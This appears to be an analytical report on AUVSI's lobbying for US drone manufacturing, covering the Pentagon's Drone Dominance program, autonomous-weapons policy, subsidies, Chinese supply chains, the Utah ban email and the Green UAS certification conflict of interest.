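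The drones have improved. At the second Gauntlet, in Colorado, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometers, whereas only 24 percent of drones in the first had reached 10 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 more drones from the winners. Zoldi gives the second round's budget as $300 million, which again works out to $5,000 per drone, though officials said the new models were cheaper.

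If the plan holds, about 250,000 of the 340,000 drones will come from the last two Gauntlet rounds. The third should take place in early 2027 and the fourth about six months later. Hegseth had promised hundreds of thousands of drones by 2027, but many will arrive in 2028 if the last winners need five months to deliver, as the Pentagon expected the first winners to.

### Did the Pentagon work with AUVSI on the plan?

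AUVSI's claim to have helped develop Drone Dominance does fairly well on the first two checks of influence. AUVSI asked for large orders in September 2024, more than a year before the program began, and the Pentagon has since placed them with money that Congress provided. Earlier, in July 2025, Hegseth ordered the services to buy small drones faster and let commanders at about the rank of colonel buy their own. AUVSI said at the time that this guidance reflected its input, including recommendations from a white paper on stabilizing demand and expanding production.

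But almost any drone manufacturer would have asked for large orders. AUVSI's 2024 requests did not include the fly-offs, published prices or shrinking list of winners that distinguish Drone Dominance.

There is little outside confirmation. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils Drone Dominance Program with ‘Gauntlets’* (2025) reported that officials "worked directly with AUVSI and its member companies" on the request for information and the new way of buying. The reporter stated this as fact, but the rest of the passage quotes Robbins, and the Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about the program. In written testimony, West, the Pentagon's senior advisor for Drone Dominance, credited Congress's reforms and funding and the intent of the president and Hegseth.

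The Pentagon asked companies for comments before the first Gauntlet, and Metz later said that vendors' feedback had led the program to consider separate contests for short-range and long-range drones. The second Gauntlet had two such categories. AUVSI provided venues for these conversations. Robbins interviewed Metz for the webinar and moderated a panel with him at AUVSI's main trade show in May 2026 (McNabb, 2026, *Drone Dominance*). AUVSI clearly had access to the program's managers, and its claim to have worked with them is plausible, but no public evidence links a particular feature of the plan to the association.

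### From an initiative to a command

In 2026 the Pentagon abandoned the loose structure that Hicks had chosen. A memo dated June 29 and published on July 1 put nearly all its drone programs under one office, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems. According to Scanlon (2026), in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*, the office oversees small and medium-sized drones, uncrewed boats, ground robots, counter-drone systems and the software that guides them. The services keep the largest programs, such as the Air Force's drone wingmen for fighter jets and the Navy's medium uncrewed vessel. The new office now leads purchases of most types of uncrewed system, a role the services had under Replicator.

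This gives AUVSI something close to the permanent buyer it wanted. In August 2026, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon had detailed plans to spend nearly $55 billion on Replicator's replacement, compared with about $1 billion for Replicator over two years. Much of the $55 billion still depended on the unfinished appropriations.

In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that the new office had delivered more than 25,000 systems to US forces in the Middle East that year, for about $782 million. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), more than 24,000 of these were defenses against drones. Only about 1,400 were attack drones or uncrewed vessels, the kinds of system that Hicks had promised in the thousands, so the office's first results look more like Replicator's than the total suggests.

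Hegseth went further on September 30, 2026, and proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters with a four-star commander and some of the powers of a military service. Each service would also create its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of November 30 set deadlines of January 7, 2027 for choosing a commander and October 1, 2027 for starting operations. A new combatant command needs legislation (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), but the officials in charge wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

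Some of the military's traditional supporters oppose a robotic command. The Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA contained its own plan for one, and the Air & Space Forces Association's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) warned that the plan would greatly complicate the development of robotic and autonomous systems. The association backs the Air Force, which could lose programs and money to a new command. AUVSI's 2024 letter asked for a better way to buy such systems, which does not necessarily require a command.

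### How much autonomy, and who decides to fire?

Pilots fly most Drone Dominance aircraft by remote control, so the aircraft are less autonomous than the name of the new command implies. Some of the best performers in the first Gauntlet trailed a fiber-optic cable, which keeps the pilot connected where radio fails. Many successful attacks used automated terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone through the last part of its flight. Typically the pilot has already chosen the target, and the software keeps the drone on it if the signal drops.

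The competition now rewards more autonomy. For the second Gauntlet, Metz wanted drones that either had jam-resistant communications or could hit a target on their own after losing contact. He also wanted one operator to manage several drones. Replicator's coordination software is similarly meant to help people manage drones, but on a larger scale. Each of these steps leaves a person less time to judge an individual strike.

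When Hicks launched Replicator, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons was Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It does not require a person to approve every strike, so an operator who sets the target type, area and time limits may satisfy it even if software then picks the individual target.

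Arms-control groups such as Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition reject that approach and want a treaty that would require meaningful human control and ban weapons that target people autonomously. They argue that a machine cannot weigh the value of a human life, and that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible when it kills the wrong person. On this view, Replicator's combination of large numbers of drones, short deadlines and coordination software is dangerous even if every drone works as designed, because a few operators cannot examine hundreds of targets during an attack.

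Hicks addressed such worries at the launch by promising to field the systems in line with the Pentagon's "responsible and ethical approach to AI and autonomous systems" and saying they would "empower our warfighters — not overpower or undercut their abilities". Her promise commits the Pentagon to its own policy, but the groups complain that this policy lets human judgment end before the software selects a particular target.

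In both AUVSI's 2023 endorsement of Replicator and his 2024 column, Robbins treated autonomy as a capability the military should acquire faster. He did not mention limits on autonomous weapons in either. AUVSI's members have a commercial stake in such limits, because a rule requiring a person to approve each strike would make software for coordinated attacks less valuable.

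## How does AUVSI want to expand the US drone industry, and who objects?

AUVSI wants the federal government to buy from and finance US drone makers until they are big enough to compete with Chinese ones. The Pentagon has adopted much of this plan for military drones. The strongest objections come from police, rescue teams and small operators, who rely on Chinese drones and would pay more to replace them. Critics also accuse AUVSI of hiding its support for bans and of gaining from rules that favor drones it certifies.

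### The argument

In September 2023 AUVSI launched the Partnership for Drone Competitiveness, a coalition of US and allied drone makers and some of their customers. Its supporters included AeroVironment, Skydio, BRINC and the energy company Avangrid, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUVSI Launches Partnership for Drone Competitiveness*. AUVSI also published a white paper of proposals, which it promoted at a Capitol Hill press conference that November. A representative of DJI, the company the coalition most wanted to displace, had once sat on AUVSI's board.

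Robbins (2024) gave a full version of the argument to two House Homeland Security subcommittees:

1. The Chinese government subsidized its drone makers, which expanded production and sold drones in the United States very cheaply.
2. US companies lost the largest markets, so they made too few drones to bring their costs down.
3. Investors would not pay for expansion without the prospect of large sales.
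4. US drones therefore stayed expensive, and buyers kept choosing Chinese ones.

AUVSI wants the government to break this circle by increasing demand and providing capital at the same time. Cheap loans alone would leave companies with new factories but no customers, and grants to buyers would do little if US factories could not fill the orders.

DJI made 96 percent of the drones detected in US airspace through late 2025, according to federally funded research cited by Robbins (2026). The reason for its dominance is less certain. In 2024, Robbins cited a Washington Post finding that at least four firms that had invested in DJI had close ties to the Chinese government, but he did not estimate how much state support had lowered DJI's prices. He also conceded that Chinese drones had for years been much more capable than others, which weakens his 2026 claim that they won because they were cheaper,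 not because they were "necessarily superior". A US company that matched DJI's prices in those years might still have lost.

### The remedies

Grants would create orders for US drones by reducing what police and fire departments pay for them. The white paper endorsed a $100 million program to help state, local and tribal governments inspect infrastructure with US-made drones (McNabb 2023, *AUVSI’s Partnership for Drone Competitiveness*). AUVSI later worked with members of Congress on the Drones for First Responders Act, which would fund grants with a new tariff on Chinese drones. The tariff would help US makers by raising the price of Chinese drones and funding purchases of US ones. But it is also meant to reduce imports of Chinese drones, and as imports fell, so would the revenue for grants.

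Companies would receive tax credits for drones and components that they make and sell in the United States, which would offset part of the cost of each unit. Loan guarantees would shift the risk of financing new factories from lenders to taxpayers. If a company defaulted, the government would repay the lender, so lenders could charge less interest or lend to startups they would otherwise refuse.

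Robbins took the semiconductor industry as a model. Congress gave it $39 billion and a 25 percent investment tax credit, and more than $200 billion in private investment followed. Companies respond to subsidies on that scale, although some would have built factories anyway.

AUVSI also wants easier access to critical minerals, since electric motors need rare-earth magnets. The Pentagon's own orders are too small to create that supply. It estimates that it accounts for less than 0.1 percent of global demand for such materials, according to the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers then chaired by Michael Bloomberg.

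Looser export controls would let US factories make more drones without extra Pentagon spending. In January 2026, AUVSI asked the Senate Armed Services Committee to support changes to the Missile Technology Control Regime, an international agreement that limits exports of missiles and large drones (Smith (2026), in *AUVSI Calls for FMS, Export Control Reform to Boost Allied Defense Cooperation*). AUVSI objects to the regime's thresholds of 300 kilometers for range and 500 kilograms for payload, and it wants attritable drones excluded. It also wants US companies to share technical data on drones more freely with close allies.

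AUVSI argued that the regime had helped non-members "such as the PRC and Turkey" to capture more than 60 percent of drone exports. Turkey has belonged to the regime since 1997, so being outside it can't explain Turkey's success. Small quadcopters fall far below the regime's thresholds, so the change would mostly benefit makers of larger or longer-range aircraft.

### Does the diagnosis hold?

The Defense Innovation Board largely agreed with AUVSI in January 2025. After interviewing more than 150 officials, service members, company founders and technical experts, it concluded that the core problem for US manufacturers was the lack of a "clear and consistent demand signal" from the Pentagon. One company had supplied about 1,000 mid-sized drones in a year without receiving an order for more than 100. Small orders raise the price of each drone and delay deliveries because the manufacturer cannot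 plan production or buy parts efficiently. The board also warned that private investors would leave if the Pentagon did not become a reliable customer. Some of this evidence came from companies that wanted larger orders, so it is not fully independent of AUVSI's case.

The board told the Pentagon to choose specific companies and give them long-term funding, which would leave out many of AUVSI's members. It also recommended tracing the supply chains of only the most vital and vulnerable components, because broader rules would raise prices and discourage new companies.

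Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial base policy, gave a different explanation at AUVSI's trade show in May 2026. He said the United States had never lacked demand for weapons, only the capacity to fill orders, according to Autonomy Global's *Pentagon’s Top Industrial Base Official Delivers Unvarnished Assessment at XPONENTIAL 2026*. The late deliveries to Drone Dominance fit his account. Senator Ruben Gallego, however, said in 2026 that the demand signal in the NDAA was still too weak for industry to invest, according to the Reagan Foundation (2026). Both may be right, since a large order today cannot immediately replace the factories and suppliers that years of small orders failed to support.

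Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tested part of the argument using AUVSI's own drone database. *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market* (Miller, Bresnick and colleagues, 2025) matched the database's listings to financial records and examined 122 US companies. Most were privately held and founded since 2010, and many were small startups, as AUVSI's account would predict. But investors were still backing the industry, with 283 deals between January 2010 and June 2025, although companies disclosed too little to estimate the deals' total value. The researchers also found that most, if not all, US drone companies keep their manufacturing capacity private, so outsiders cannot tell how many drones the industry could make.

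Capital has become easier to find since then. AUVSI counts $47 billion in private investment in 170 US companies since the start of 2025, and 57 announcements of new manufacturing, according to DroneXL's *AUVSI’s Robbins Defends Broader-Than-Asked FCC Drone Ban* (2026). Some of that manufacturing may never happen, and AUVSI has an interest in showing growth. Even so, $47 billion suggests that the industry as a whole isn't short of capital, which weakens the case for broad loan guarantees. Component makers and smaller companies may still need them, depending on how investors divided the money.

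### What the Pentagon and Congress adopted

Hegseth's July 2025 memorandum on small drones came closest to AUVSI's program. In it, he told the armed services to expand US production through direct government loans and advance purchase commitments, in which the Pentagon promises to buy a product before the company has made it. The company can then show lenders a future sale. AUVSI said both measures "closely align" with its longstanding recommendations.

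The two documents share more goals than methods. The white paper called for loan guarantees, under which a private lender provides the money. Its closest proposal to Hegseth's loans was that the Office of Strategic Capital, which finances companies important to national security, give priority to drones and their components. Neither McNabb nor Inside Unmanned Systems lists advance purchase commitments among the paper's proposals. The White House had already set the direction in an executive order on drones, which Hegseth was carrying out.

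The money came from the reconciliation law that Congress passed the same month. According to AUVSI, the law included billions of dollars for US-made small drones, loitering munitions and counter-drone technology. It also funded Drone Dominance, and Robbins claimed in May 2026 that AUVSI had helped secure the program's $1.1 billion (Autonomy Global's *AUVSI’s Michael Robbins Opens XPONENTIAL 2026 With a Clear-Eyed Call*). At the March 2026 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, a senator said this demand "must be continued for quite a few years" to rebuild supply chains.

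In October 2026 Hegseth said the Pentagon was seeking about $50 billion more through reconciliation to produce far more autonomous systems. This is separate from the $53.6 billion the Pentagon had requested for drones and related programs in its regular 2027 budget (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Only $16.9 billion of the regular request was for buying uncrewed systems, with another $14.4 billion for defenses against them and $13.5 billion for supplying forces in contested areas.

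Congress has not approved the extra $50 billion and is unlikely to do so this year, since Senator Coons said in November that there was no time for another reconciliation bill. Hegseth described the money as a one-time investment. AUVSI would no doubt welcome it, but has argued since 2023 that companies need orders they can count on every year.

### Chinese parts and Army factories

New factories will not end US dependence on China if they assemble Chinese parts. The Defense Innovation Board found that most high-quality batteries and small brushless motors came from China, while manufacturers elsewhere often made too few or charged too much. When China sanctioned Skydio in October 2024, the company had to ration batteries. In his May 2026 keynote, Robbins showed estimates from the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, that China supplied 93 percent of processed rare earths and 90 percent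 of cobalt magnets.

Output is harder to measure. Robbins told the same audience that the first round of Drone Dominance had produced 30,000 orders, but the program's tracker later showed fewer. The deliveries so far show that US companies can make thousands of small drones, but not that they can do so cheaply without the Chinese parts the first round still allowed.

From June 30, 2027, a ban on Pentagon contracts with listed Chinese military companies, including DJI, will extend to indirect suppliers. According to DroneXL, Cadenazzi said the real difficulty lay three to five levels down the supply chain, where the Pentagon has the least information. Tracing suppliers that far down is close to the broad tracing that the Defense Innovation Board warned would raise prices.

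AUVSI itself now recommends a more gradual sequence for robots. In July 2026 Robbins supported a bill that would restrict finished Chinese robots first and have the government study their components before acting on them. He acknowledged that replacing a drone component can require a company to find new suppliers, redesign the aircraft and recertify it, which often takes several years.

The Army plans to address the shortage by making drones and parts in its own depots through its SkyFoundry program. According to Aviation Today (2026), Rock Island Arsenal in Illinois would make frames, Tobyhanna Army Depot in Pennsylvania would make motors and electronics, and Red River Army Depot in Texas would make propellers. In October 2025, the Army's vice chief of staff, General James Mingus, predicted output of 10,000 drones a month within a year, DefenseScoop reported. Tobyhanna opened its motor assembly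 line only on June 30, 2026 (U.S. Army's *New Army capability advances DOW drone initiatives*).

SkyFoundry could take orders away from AUVSI's members, or it could sell them the motors they lack. Nadia Schadlow of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, opposed a proposal to put the program into the fiscal 2026 NDAA. In *Commercial Innovation, Not Government Production, Will Win Drone War*, she argued that a government-owned plant making up to one million drones could undercut the commercial companies that Hegseth said he wanted to rely on.

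AUVSI does not appear to have taken a public position on SkyFoundry. In *Modernizing Defense Acquisition to Win on the Uncrewed Battlefield*, an Inside Unmanned Systems article on the same bill, Robbins called for buying more commercial products but did not mention SkyFoundry. His argument weighs against government production, but AUVSI has reason to stay quiet because its members include both drone assemblers and component makers.

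Congress left room for a compromise. It told the working group on small drones to consider SkyFoundry alongside other arrangements, including privately owned factories on Army sites and government plants run by contractors (ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 914*). By August 2026 the Army was also moving toward partnership, and Tobyhanna Army Depot had signed a cooperative agreement with the drone company Darkhive (Grant 2026, *Tobyhanna Army Depot enters first-of-its-kind arrangement for rapid sUAS component production*).

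### The Utah email

The most damaging charge against AUVSI is that it supported immediate bans in private while opposing them in public. The evidence comes from a Utah bill that state senator Wayne Harper introduced on January 22, 2024. As filed, the bill would have prohibited government entities from buying or operating drones made in certain foreign countries, with no special effective date to delay the ban (Utah Legislature (2024)).

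The next day, an AUVSI government affairs manager emailed Harper to "express our support" for the section on drones. A drone advocate obtained the email through a public records request, and DroneXL's *The DJI Drone Ban Controversy at Hand* (2024) published an excerpt, in which AUVSI did not ask for a transition period.

On February 27, Robbins said in a webinar that AUVSI did not support anything that would immediately end public safety agencies' use of Chinese drones. He said it also did not support anything that would ban them for drone service providers or the general public.

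By then the bill had changed. On February 2, Harper proposed delaying the ban until July 2028 and limiting it to inspections of critical infrastructure (Utah Legislature's *Advanced Air Mobility and Aeronautics Amendments*, 2024). A later version, which the Legislature amended on February 29, kept the narrower scope and added exceptions but dropped the delay. Under current law, one condition for using a Chinese drone on such an inspection is that the operator removes the data before connecting the drone to the internet (FindLaw's *Utah Code Title 72. Transportation Code § 72-10-1202*).

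The email contradicts AUVSI's stated policy, because AUVSI endorsed a ban on government use with no transition period. Robbins's statement about public safety was more defensible by late February, when the bill no longer affected ordinary police and rescue flights. His assurance to service providers was weaker, because the bill also covered contractors who inspected infrastructure for public bodies. If AUVSI still supported the section, it supported restricting some of those providers.

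DroneXL later wrote that AUVSI had also privately backed an immediate ban in Florida, but the email DroneXL had published was only about Utah. Robbins told Congress that AUVSI had "resolutely opposed" Florida's ban.

AUVSI's public position has also shifted. At the February 2024 webinar, Robbins said AUVSI opposed the Countering CCP Drones Act, the House precursor to Section 1709, because it had no transition period. In December 2025 AUVSI applauded the FCC for listing DJI. By May 2026 Robbins was defending the FCC's decision to cover all foreign-made drones, although AUVSI had asked for a narrower one. He said the White House wanted more manufacturing in the United States, "a goal we can all get behind". Two months later, in his testimony on robots, he again argued that restrictions work best when they exempt allied countries.

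### Who pays for the transition?

Some of the people AUVSI wants to help with grants would rather keep their Chinese drones. DJ Smith, who coordinates drones for the Virginia State Police, told the 2024 webinar that his agency kept foreign models because they were "a lot better at this point". He opposed any ban or phaseout until US companies caught up. Kyle Nordfors, who flies drones for a search and rescue team in Utah, said taking away the best drones would cost lives. In 2026 he told the FCC that no US-made model matched the ones his team flew, according to DroneXL's *Utah Rescue Captain Tells DC the FCC Drone Ban Will Cost Lives*.

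Robbins replied in his 2024 testimony that US and allied companies had "largely closed the capability gap in most use cases", and that many agencies were happy with their new drones. He based the second claim on conversations with departments, so it is no stronger evidence than Smith's and Nordfors's complaints. A fair test would compare particular models on the same missions, because a drone with a camera as good as DJI's can still be worse for a mountain rescue if it flies for less time or handles wind badly.

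There is little dispute that US drones cost more. Robbins acknowledged a "significant cost gap", and at a Partnership event Jeff Thompson, whose company Red Cat owns the US manufacturer Teal Drones, said it was "very difficult to compete on price" (Inside Unmanned Systems' *Industry, Government Officials Tout Partnership to Promote Domestic Drone Market*). DroneXL argued in February 2026 that restrictions had left US pilots with fewer choices at higher prices, but gave no price figures. The falling prices planned for Drone Dominance don't show that civilian drones will get cheaper, because the military is buying simple attack drones, not aircraft with the cameras and reliability that a rescue team needs.

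AUVSI wants governments to fund the switch from Chinese drones. Florida grounded its agencies' Chinese drones before authorizing $25 million for replacements. Robbins applauded the funding and told other governments to provide both money and time before a ban took effect. Small private operators would benefit less, since AUVSI designed its grant proposals mainly for public agencies, infrastructure operators and farmers. A wedding photographer or roof inspector, for example, would pay the higher price of a replacement without help.

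### Green UAS and Blue UAS

AUVSI also has a direct financial interest in security rules, because it sells a certification that helps companies show they comply. The Pentagon's Blue UAS list covers drones that meet its cybersecurity and supply-chain requirements. DIU, which ran the list when Robbins testified in 2024, assessed only drones that the military might use, so police departments and other civilian buyers had few vetted models to choose from.

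AUVSI created Green UAS with DIU to fill that gap. It applies the same requirements as Blue UAS and adds a review of the drone's remote connections, such as Wi-Fi and 5G. A company with a Green certificate can seek Blue approval if it wants to sell to the military. In April 2024 AUVSI and DIU agreed to share data from their assessments.

The conflict of interest is clearest in the DETECT Act, a 2024 Senate bill to have federal standards officials write cybersecurity guidelines for the government's drones. AUVSI supported the bill, which named Green UAS as a best practice for those officials to consider. Robbins defends Green UAS by saying that Congress never told DIU to assess every civilian drone or gave it the money to do so. That explains why buyers might want a second certification, but it doesn't justify AUVSI lobbying on rules that create demand for a certification it sells.

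The FCC's exemption for Blue UAS drones made certification more valuable, because a Green certificate can now be a foreign manufacturer's first step back into the US market. But AUVSI did not ask for that advantage, since the narrower listing it wanted would have let companies from allied countries sell new models without any certificate.
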